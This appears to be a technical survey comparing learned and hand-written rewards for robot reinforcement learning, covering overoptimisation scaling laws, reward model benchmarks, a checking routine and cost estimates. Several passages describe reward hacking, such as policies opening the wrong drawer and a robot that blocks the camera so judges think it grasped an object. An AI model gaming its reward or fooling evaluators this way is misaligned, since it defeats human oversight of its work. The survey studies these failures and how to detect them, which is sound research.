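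Hiding a relevant input from the reward model did more damage. When the reward model's inputs left out the food, the feeding policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99%, even though its inputs also left out the food. A reward model may therefore need more inputs than the policy does.

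Errors in the comparisons also hurt the policies while leaving test accuracy high. A model with 99.5% validation accuracy trained a worse policy than one that had learned from less data and reached 98.5%. For scratching, neither more comparisons nor a larger network helped. Performance rose sharply only after the researchers gave the model an extra input recording whether the robot had just completed a scratch. Someone had to define that input by hand, which is part of the work that learning a reward was supposed to avoid.

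All the comparisons in the main experiments were made before policy training. In Christiano and colleagues' training loop, people keep judging new clips as the policy changes, so they would soon have seen the arm spinning and judged it worse.

### Rewards that work for only one agent

When a reward model is updated with new judgements during training, it only has to be accurate about what the current policy is doing, so it can guide one agent well without being a good description of the task. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by freezing the finished reward and training a new agent on it from scratch.

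Their main experiment used Half-Cheetah, the simulated runner. Each reward model learned from 2,000 simulated comparisons, collected over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the original agent trained between rounds, from a total of one million steps to eight million. At each setting, they fitted ten reward models and trained five new agents on each model.

When the original agent trained for longer, it ran better, but the new agents did worse. The comparisons may explain this. With eight million steps of training, the original agent became good early, so most of the clips showed good running and few showed the transition from bad to good. A new agent starts out running badly, and the reward model had few examples of that stage to learn from.

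In a gridworld, the errors had a different cause. The agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. The original agent mostly stayed there, so the data included little from the other room, and a single reward network sometimes gave cells in that other room a very high reward by accident. Some new agents sought out those cells and earned almost nothing, while others did better than the original. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The networks make these errors in different cells, so if one gives a cell 10 and the other four give it 0, the average is only 2. Averaging would not have helped the feeding robot, because five networks trained on attempts from the front could all learn the same signed difference.

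These are simple tasks with simulated judges, and in another small gridworld, longer training didn't cause the same harm. The failure matters to a team that wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a new robot, but not to a team that only wants the one policy, since it can keep the policy and discard the reward.

### How much optimisation a reward can take

If a learned reward is reliable only near its training data, the policy should not move too far from that data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can move before its performance gets worse. The experiments used language models, which make it easy to repeat the process many times. A large "gold" reward model took the place of human judges and labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which smaller reward models learned. Gao and colleagues then optimised a policy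 against each small model and tracked the scores from both the small model and the gold model. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

They measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when its outputs have the same probabilities as the original policy's and grows as they diverge. With $d$ for the square root of this divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

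$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The left formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score, and the right formula is for reinforcement learning. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly errors in the reward model later offset that improvement.

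For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

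Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from the original policy, so it did not overoptimise more. With the hand-written rewards of Pan and colleagues, by contrast, more capable agents often did worse. Many teams add a penalty for moving away from the original policy, which in this experiment had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. When Tien and colleagues penalised leaving the training data, their policies got even worse.

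Later work has found the same curve elsewhere and added to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a permitted divergence of $K$ (not the coverage factor above), they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

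$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The smaller of the two sets the limit, so the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the ceiling by only 41%. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is drawn independently at random and that the comparisons are chosen without knowing which answers are good. The formula also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well, again with a large model in place of people.

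Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories using two kinds of judge. One wrote out its reasoning before choosing the better story, and the other chose directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak score. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold judge was also a learned model, and it agreed with readers' votes 79% of the time.

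The constants from these text experiments won't carry over to robots, so they would have to be measured separately. But in both groups of experiments, a reward's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor predictor of how reliable it would be during training.

### One reward model for many robot tasks

A reward model fitted to one task needs new data and new checks for another. Several groups now train general robot reward models, which score a video of a robot against a written instruction. If one model could score folding, pouring and stacking, a team could add a task by writing a new instruction.

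*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) surveys 114 such methods and sorts them by what they estimate: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or how much time or future reward remains. Many models combine several of these estimates. A quarter of the way through a task, a progress score should be about 0.25 whoever is controlling the robot, but an estimate of future reward also depends on how good the policy is. All of these outputs are called rewards, so a team has to check what a model estimates before training on its output.

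The survey also introduces a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, with 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures are ones that policies really make. Annotators marked when the robot met each condition of the task, when it lost one again, and whether each camera showed enough to judge. Four contrast tests separate success from things that usually accompany it:

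- The robot makes the right motion without the effect, such as wiping a table and leaving the stain.
- It handles an object well but uses the wrong object or puts it in the wrong place.
- It achieves something and then undoes it.
- The camera does not show the part of the scene that matters.

Of the 27 evaluators tested, 19 were specialised robot reward models and most of the others were general-purpose models that accept images. The best were good at judging finished attempts. Three of them gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of cases, compared with less than half for a random choice. This is accurate enough to help choose between attempts or filter training data.

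None of the 27 reliably noticed when the robot lost progress. These are three of the results:

| Evaluator | Agreement with elapsed time | Agreement with final completion | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

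The first two columns of numbers are correlations. Many papers report the correlation with elapsed time in successful videos, reasoning that a good progress score should rise as the robot works. A clock that ignores the video scores a perfect 1.00 on this measure but detects no setbacks. Among specialised single-camera models, VLAC-Cut had the best balance on setbacks, but it missed almost three quarters of them. It also gave about half the failed attempts in the first two contrast tests a score typical of a completed attempt.

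General-purpose models often noticed when a robot dropped something but rarely when it put an object in the wrong place, which looks like progress unless you check the instruction. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the whole shelf. Of the nine evaluators whose scores the researchers plotted, five lowered their scores and two ended higher than before the fall.

When the important part of the scene was hidden from the camera, nearly every evaluator became less accurate, and none had an output for cases it couldn't determine. Extra cameras helped models with a separate input for each view. Bigger versions of the same model were not much better.

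The benchmark does not train policies on these scores, so it doesn't measure how much harm the errors would do in training. Choosing the best of ten finished attempts uses the reward model once, on behaviour that already exists, whereas a policy trained on step-by-step scores has thousands of chances to find a motion that the model scores too highly.

### Videos that people mark down

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, compared the rewards from three general reward models with the judgments of people who watched the same real robots. For picking and placing objects, the models ranked 72–77% of pairs of attempts in the same order as the people did. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, the figure was 52–62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot was supposed to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid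 hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring method, because the researchers added up the rewards from every frame, so a long, poor attempt can score higher than a short, good one.

They blame the training data, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Robot failures are expensive to produce, and teams usually discard the recordings of them. One of the three models learned about failure from altered recordings of successes, which don't look much like real failures.

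To test this explanation, the researchers added examples of failure to a model's prompt, which required no retraining. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding images from real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step rewards for those failures improved it by about 10% on the hardest tasks. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain on a new task could be smaller.

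Another explanation is that cameras miss forces, sounds and touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged these attempts accurately without feeling the forces either. That reply works for a lid that visibly hits a bowl, but it wouldn't work for the excessive force of the scratching robot in the BIRD study.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues trained policies on general reward models. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The starting policy succeeded on 17% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead on 14%. Training on Robometer, a general reward model, raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. The same amount of training on the simulator's own measure of completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6, with the latter increase within the margin of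 error.

The team then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Training on Robometer raised the success rate from 11% to 18% and the wrong-drawer rate from 8% to 24%. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had much the same effect in simulation.

This reward would have passed two common checks. The success rate rose during training, and Robometer ranked a success above a failure in 85% of pairs. But in most of the failures the robot opened nothing, which made them easy to rank below a success. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer ranked only 54% of pairs correctly.

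The reward model didn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for training to make it more common. A standard result says that the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the attempt's reward. The example below uses $\beta = 0.5$ and gives every attempt of one kind that kind's average score:

| Outcome | Before training | Average score | Predicted after | Measured after |
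|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failures | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Both kinds of drawer opening score far above the overall average of 0.32, so both become more common and the feeble attempts become rarer. The value of $\beta$ was chosen to give a change of about the right size, but any value makes both kinds more common at first.

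This suggests a check before training. The team runs the starting policy, labels each attempt by outcome, and scores them all with the learned reward. If a type of failure scores above the average of the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The check was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one arrangement of a cube-stacking task, it predicted that stacking the wrong cube would become more common, and training raised the share of attempts that did so from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements it predicted no increase, and wrong stacks disappeared. The check takes a few hundred attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. However, someone has to think of labeling the wrong drawer as a separate outcome, and the studies covered only two tasks.

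They also found a fix. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction does not mention back where it started, renders new images and has Robometer score those. An attempt that opened the upper drawer now looks as if nothing happened. With this reward, the success rate rose by 14.1 points, and the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by only 1.9. But if the program can close the upper drawer in the simulator, it can also read how far the middle one is open, so it could measure success directly. The fix saves work only where listing the relevant objects is easier than writing a success check for each task.

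### A testing routine

**Held-out failures.** Before training a policy, the team should collect attempts from the policy it plans to improve and sort the failures by type. The four contrast tests are a good starting list of types. The team should compare the reward model's scores for each type separately, because an average over all failures mostly reflects the ones that are easy to detect. An attempt that looks competent but violates the instruction is more useful for this test than ten more in which the gripper misses.

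**Distance from a known reward.** If the team has a trusted reward for some version of the task, for example in a simulator, it can compare the learned reward with it directly. Comparing raw numbers would be misleading, since two rewards can differ in scale or by potential-based shaping and still favour the same policies. Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, removes these differences. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a random next state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random states. EPIC first replaces each reward with

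$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m.$$

Any shaping in $R$ cancels out of this expression. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposite. Computing it doesn't require training a policy, and it can reveal errors that don't show up in a trained policy's behavior. Suppose the user ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent appears to work perfectly as long as it can reach A, but when A is unavailable it chooses C, the worst outcome.

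The distance depends heavily on the transitions used to calculate it. For the arm that blocks the camera, with each attempt treated as a single step, the distance is 0.07 if the three behaviours appear as often as in the data and 0.71 if they appear equally often. Tien and colleagues found a similar dependence in practice. Measured on the training data, rewards learned from noisy comparisons were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean ones, but measured on the behaviour of the trained policies, they were further away. A designer should therefore calculate the distance on varied behaviour, including some from a policy trained on the learned reward.

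EPIC is easiest to use when the true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it this way to test rewards from a model that matches images to text, and the calculation reduces to the correlation between the learned reward and the goal labels. A team without a trusted reward can still measure the distances between several learned ones. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right, though this is weak evidence if all of them were learned from the same data.

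A team that plans to reuse the learned reward should freeze it and train several new agents from scratch. If the agents perform badly, the team can compare their return under the learned reward with that of a policy known to be good. This comparison will show whether the reward or the algorithm is at fault, as it did for Tien and colleagues.

People should watch the attempts that the reward model scores highest, taken from several points in training. In the camera example, someone who watched 100 random attempts from the original data would have about a 10% chance of seeing the trick even once. Sorting the attempts by learned reward would put it at the top. If the model's input may hide the problem, reviewers also need a second camera or the simulator's force readings.

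The team should add the attempts that people reject to the data, with their new labels, and refit the reward model before continuing. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. As the policy improves, its clips show mostly good behaviour. McKinney and colleagues' results suggest also keeping plenty of clumsy early attempts in the data, so that the reward model can still train a new policy from scratch.

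## What side-by-side comparisons show, and what each route costs

A fair comparison between a hand-written reward and a learned one needs the same task, the same learning algorithm and a score that favours neither. Many published comparisons don't meet the last condition, because they use the hand-written reward to score both policies.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues ran the first large comparison. In eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, they hid the built-in reward from the agent and trained it on comparisons of short clips instead. Either people made these comparisons, or a script picked the clip with the higher built-in reward. The researchers also trained an agent directly on the built-in reward, and they used that reward to score all the agents.

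On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the learned rewards to nearly match the built-in ones, although training was less stable. With 1,400 scripted comparisons, the learned rewards did slightly better, perhaps because they also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, except on a robot called Ant, where people did clearly better than the script. They had been told to prefer an upright robot, which turned out to be good guidance. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

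Atari was harder. With scripted answers, the agent matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, reached a similar level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never matched it on Space Invaders and Breakout. With 5,500 human answers, the results were mostly similar to those with scripted answers or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent never cleared the first level with human answers, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* lists Qbert and Breakout as games where the method "failed to work at all".

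In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained by people, who gave credit for catching up with the next car, beat the one trained on the game's score. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score.

These results show that comparisons can replace a known reward on many tasks, but the evidence from human comparisons is limited. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, and one of the researchers made the comparisons for two of the robot tasks.

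### Two hours of coding or one hour of judging

The same team also tried a task with no built-in reward, a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand:

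$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,b)$$

Here $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is height, $p$ measures how hard the motors drive the joints in the direction they are already turning, and $b$ is backward speed. The formula has no term for a clean landing. It produced a backflip, but OpenAI describes it as "a lot less elegant". The developers supplied both this judgment and the comparisons.

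*Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison and counted the flips. It added a third method, in which a person watches a short clip of the robot beside the matching part of a backflip video and rates their similarity from 1 to 5.

| Training reward | Human answers | Best score on the hand-written reward | Backflips in 8 seconds |
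|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0 | 19,860 | 2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |
| Learned from a video and ratings | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |

The hand-written reward beat comparisons here, though the comparison method had well under half of the 900 answers used in the original experiment. The third row is more interesting. The robot that learned from the video scored about a sixth as much as the robot trained on the formula, yet it did the same number of backflips. Anyone who looked only at the score would have called the method a failure. (The video showed a robot trained on the hand-written reward, so the two methods were not fully independent. A YouTube video of a person doing a backflip also worked.)

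### When the hand-written reward keeps the score

In the usual experiment, a script adds up a hand-written reward $R$ over each of two clips and picks the one with the higher total. A reward model $\hat R$ learns from the script's choices, and an agent trains on $\hat R$. The researchers then report how much $R$ this agent earned, alongside the result for an agent trained directly on $R$.

The learned reward has little chance of winning this comparison. If $\hat R$ copies $R$ perfectly, the two agents tie. The agent trained on $\hat R$ can score higher only if $\hat R$ happens to guide learning better, as it may have done for Christiano and colleagues. Any mistake in $R$ also carries over into $\hat R$ without lowering either agent's score. For example, if $R$ has no penalty for slamming a leg into the ground, neither the script nor the score penalizes it.

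This is still a reasonable test of an algorithm. It takes few resources, is repeatable, and shows whether the algorithm can recover a known reward from a limited number of answers. But the reason to ask people is to get a better reward than the one an engineer wrote, and this test can't show whether that would happen.

Replacing the script with people solves only part of the problem if results are still measured against $R$. Christiano and colleagues told the people judging their simulated cheetah to prefer the robot that moved right as fast as possible, so the judges were largely applying the built-in reward. In the *CRED* (2026) user study, people taught a robot arm not to pass over electronics, an instruction the researchers chose so that it would define a true reward to score against. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts every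 answer that conflicts with the built-in reward as a mistake, and reports error rates of 10.8% and 12.8% for experts using two interfaces. In some of those cases, the experts may have noticed something that the reward left out.

People sometimes disagree with a reward for good reason. In the user study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), labellers saw each clip's return under the true reward, to help with close calls. For some pairs, most labellers still chose the clip with the lower return, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect.

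This makes it hard to interpret the small gaps that researchers report between human and scripted answers. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that ratings from eight people worked slightly less well than simulated ratings, and attributes this to human noise. Noise may be the cause, but an agent that had learned to move in a way people prefer would also lose points on the built-in reward, and the two cases would look the same in the score.

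A better method is to have people who took no part in the training judge the finished policies. Hazra and colleagues did this when they compared REvolve with Eureka. Evaluators watched the two systems' best policies in pairs and preferred REvolve's on all three tasks. Both systems write rewards as code, so the comparison didn't test learned rewards, but the same procedure would work for them.

### A drone that flies loops

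*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) studies the powerloop, a manoeuvre in which a drone flies consecutive vertical circles. The hand-written reward increases with speed along a target circle and penalises leaving the circle's plane or giving jerky commands. Only one of the study's two main results involves a person.

In drone flying, a new way of learning a reward from comparisons reached 88.4% of the hand-written reward's performance, while a standard method reached 55.2%. The new method trains several reward networks, treats their disagreement as uncertainty, and gives the drone a bonus for exploring where that uncertainty is high. In both cases the hand-written reward answered the 1,000 comparisons and also scored the flights, so 100% was roughly the most either method could reach.

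| Training reward | Score, mean ± standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|
| Hand-written | 432 ± 191 |
| Comparisons, new method | 382 ± 81 |
| Comparisons, standard method | 239 ± 158 |

With so much variation and only three runs each, even the order of the rows is uncertain. A version with two of the new method's three components scored 154, worse than the standard method.

Second, the hand-written reward agreed with human judgement only 60.7% of the time. Merk and colleagues had one person compare pairs of 1.25-second clips. The person saw 1,064 pairs, skipped those that were impossible to judge, and gave 1,000 usable answers in a session that lasted 4 hours and 43 minutes, including training. Excluding 76 ties, the person and the reward agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, compared with about 462 expected from guessing.

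Because the judge had also written the reward, Merk and colleagues argue that the disagreement can't come from unfamiliarity with the task, and that the formula misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. This is plausible, and it fits with what Booth and colleagues found about experts who write rewards that don't match their own goals. But 60.7% probably overstates the problem. The program picked many of the pairs because its reward networks gave conflicting predictions about them, and the clips in such pairs are likely to be similar in quality. The figure also includes any inconsistency in the judge's own answers, which could be considerable for clips of just over a second.

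Policies from all four set-ups, including the one trained on the human answers and the one trained on the hand-written reward, flew loops in simulation and on a real 220-gram drone. The team then taught the drone a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone, without writing a reward for it or changing any settings. This is good evidence that comparisons can teach a new manoeuvre. It is still unclear whether the loops learned from a person look better than those learned from the hand-written reward. A panel of independent viewers could settle this.

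A person watching the drone can't see how much energy it uses or how fast it is rotating about each axis, just as a person watching Christiano and colleagues' clips can't see motor torques. Merk and colleagues add that the person's answers depend on the camera angle.

### A few seconds of dog motion against 13 terms

Escontrela and colleagues compared hand-written and learned style rewards using a score that neither was designed around. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with three versions of the style reward: 13 hand-written terms, a classifier trained on 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd, and no style reward at all. They then measured speed and the cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed. A lower value means the robot uses less energy per metre.

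| Commanded speed (m/s) | Actual speed, dog motion | Actual speed, 13 terms | Cost, dog motion | Cost, 13 terms | Cost, no style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The dog-motion robot used 21–32% less energy per metre than the robot trained on the 13 terms. It ran a little slower than commanded and the other robot ran a little faster, but both were off by 0.06 m/s on average. The dog-motion policy also worked on the physical robot. It changed from a pace to a canter as the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, although nobody had written a reward term for changing gait.

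This isn't a contest between a purely learned reward and a purely written one, however. The total reward was

$$r = 0.35\,r_{\text{task}} + 0.65\,r_{\text{style}},$$

and the task part, which pays for following the commanded velocity, was the same hand-written formula in every version. Writing down what a commanded velocity means is easy. Writing down what a natural gait looks like is hard, and that was the part the data replaced.

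The energy saving may not need motion data either. The 13 terms came from another team and put only small weights on motor effort, so a designer who cared mainly about energy could have weighted them differently. *LoComposition* (2026) sets operational limits as constraints, adds a term for energy use, and gets efficient walking over varied terrain without motion data or a long list of style terms. No experiment has compared this approach with using motion data, so it is unclear which saves more energy.

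Later work suggests that the hand-written part is hard to eliminate. *In-between Motion Generation Based Multi-Style Quadruped Robot Locomotion* (2025) uses the same type of learned style reward but adds back a set of regularisation terms. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) tried the motion-prior method on robot hands as a baseline. The method learned nothing with a sparse task reward and succeeded 19% of the time with a dense hand-written one. The classifier can also make training unstable. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes later fixes that change how the classifier measures the difference between the robot's motion and the data, or combine several classifiers.

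Combining hand-written and learned rewards can work well outside walking too. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added a learned reward, with a weight of 0.2, to a hand-written navigation reward. The learned reward came from people who preferred shorter, smoother paths that kept a safer distance from obstacles. With it, the agent took shorter paths on average and reached its goal more often than with the hand-written reward alone.

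### Success on real robots

For many manipulation tasks, a simpler score is how often the physical robot succeeds. By this measure, a reward that only signals success is often hard to beat.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) further trained a robot policy that rarely succeeded at two tasks, using different rewards. In one version, a person gave a reward of 1 for each success and 0 otherwise. In the others, a model used video to grade each attempt from 1 to 5.

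| Reward | Toy monkey moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person's success labels | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the gap on the drawer is only two attempts. Still, the person's labels gave the best results on both tasks, and few were needed. Training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so it would take about 86 labels if every attempt ran to full length, and somewhat more if some ended early. The person had an advantage because the training labels and the final test used the same criterion, but that criterion was also what the team wanted.

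The learned reward did well considering that neither task was in its training data. The two models also ranked in the same order by accuracy on a separate set of videos. In simulation, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on held-back attempts correlated at 0.83 with the performance of the policy it trained. This is more encouraging for checking reward models before training policies on them than the results from language models, although a policy could still exploit an individual reward model despite the strong correlation across models.

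Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, ran a similar test with more tasks and a success reward that the learned rewards did eventually beat. Their model, RARM, needs one recording of a successful attempt. It compares the last few frames of the robot's current attempt with every part of the recording and finds the best match. The robot earns a reward only when the match is a confident one and lies further along than any earlier match. These are the numbers of successes in 30 test attempts after training on 90 attempts:

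| Task | Starting policy | Success reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Robometer, the general reward model whose rewards encouraged a robot to open the wrong drawer in Luo and colleagues' tests, was no better than a success signal on three of the four tasks and much worse on the fourth, the hand-over. RARM was better than both on all four tasks. Its lead was largest on folding, a three-stage task that the robot almost never completed by chance.

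The confidence requirement seems to explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues compared the total reward for one failed and one successful attempt at folding a cloth. The failure earned 88% as much as the success under Robometer, 50% under RARM, and 189% under RARM without the confidence requirement. A learned dense reward can therefore be better or worse than a success signal alone on the same robot, depending on how it treats attempts it is unsure about.

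Neither study included a carefully tuned hand-written dense reward, but simulated tests provide part of that comparison. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) found that RoboReward beat the simulator's success signal on one task, opening a microwave, but trailed every method that gave a reward at each step. Lee and colleagues found that, on the 12 tabletop tasks used to test Reward Design Agent, policies trained from scratch with only a success signal succeeded 17% of the time, far less often than those trained on the hand-written or model-written dense rewards.

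### A price list for one task

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of one Atari experiment. A day on a rented machine cost about $25, and 5,000 human comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The estimate leaves out the engineers' pay, which is usually more than both.

To compare the routes, suppose a team wants a simulated arm to put a mug on a shelf without banging it. The simulator and the software for every route already exist. An engineer costs $100 an hour, a labeller $20 an hour, and a four-hour training run $8. The remaining numbers are guesses, based where possible on the studies in this report:

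- Writing a dense reward by hand takes two working days, like the walking reward of Hwangbo and colleagues, and ten training runs.
- A reward search trains 40 policies, as most methods in BIRD do, and uses $20 of language-model time.
- Learning from comparisons takes three rounds of 1,000 answers. The labeller has to be available for five hours per round, about as long as Merk and colleagues' session, even though the answers themselves take only 3–5 seconds each.
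- A general reward model triples the cost of a run, because the simulator has to render images and a large network has to score them. A labeller also spends two hours sorting sample attempts by outcome.
- Checking takes four hours for a reward that an engineer can read and eight hours for one that nobody can.
- For the next similar task, the engineer's design time and the labelling time halve. The training runs and the checks stay the same.

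| Route | Design (hours) | Training runs | Labelling (hours) | Computing | Checking (hours) | Total | Next task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success test only | 2 | 3 | 0 | $24 | 4 | $624 | $524 |
| Hand-written dense reward | 16 | 10 | 0 | $80 | 4 | $2,080 | $1,280 |
| Reward search | 6 | 40 | 0 | $340 | 4 | $1,340 | $1,040 |
| Comparisons | 4 | 3 | 15 | $24 | 8 | $1,524 | $1,174 |
| General reward model | 2 | 3 | 2 | $72 | 8 | $1,112 | $992 |

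The success test is by far the cheapest, so it makes sense to try it first. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) shows how little work it can take. The reward for grasping a bottle is 10 if the bottle is at least 25 centimetres up, and every task shares the same two small penalties for fast joint movement and abrupt commands. But this row applies only if the arm already succeeds now and then. If it doesn't, the team will have spent $624 to learn that. A success test also won't stop the arm from banging the mug unless someone adds a limit on contact force.

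The other four totals are within a factor of two of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in the guesses. If the engineer can write the dense reward in under ten hours instead of 16, its total falls below the total for comparisons. The backflip reward took two hours, and the ANYmal team's reward for getting up after a fall took about a week.

The price of a training run matters more. Reward search is cheaper than writing the reward by hand as long as a run costs less than about $33. On a physical robot, where someone has to supervise the run and reset the scene, a run might cost $200. The search would then cost about $9,000, the hand-written reward $4,000, comparisons $2,100 and the success test $1,200. Writing the reward by hand would also require sensors that can locate the mug.

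A learned reward that works from images could need more computing than the table allows for. Lee and colleagues trained each tabletop policy for 50 million simulated steps. A model that scores 1,000 images a second would take almost 14 hours to score every step of one such run, while a written formula would add almost no time. Yang and colleagues reduced the computing on their robot by scoring only every fourth step.

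The entry for checking is the most likely to be too low. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be grasping it. The team had to notice the problem and add thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth. A few problems like this would double the eight hours.

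Learned rewards can save more on later tasks than the table assumes, if the tasks are similar enough. After teaching the one-legged robot to backflip, Gandhi and colleagues taught it to hop with only 55 new ratings. The robot scored 767 on a hand-written hopping reward, compared with 433 when a similarity model started from scratch with the same number of ratings. An agent trained directly on the hopping reward scored 1,007.

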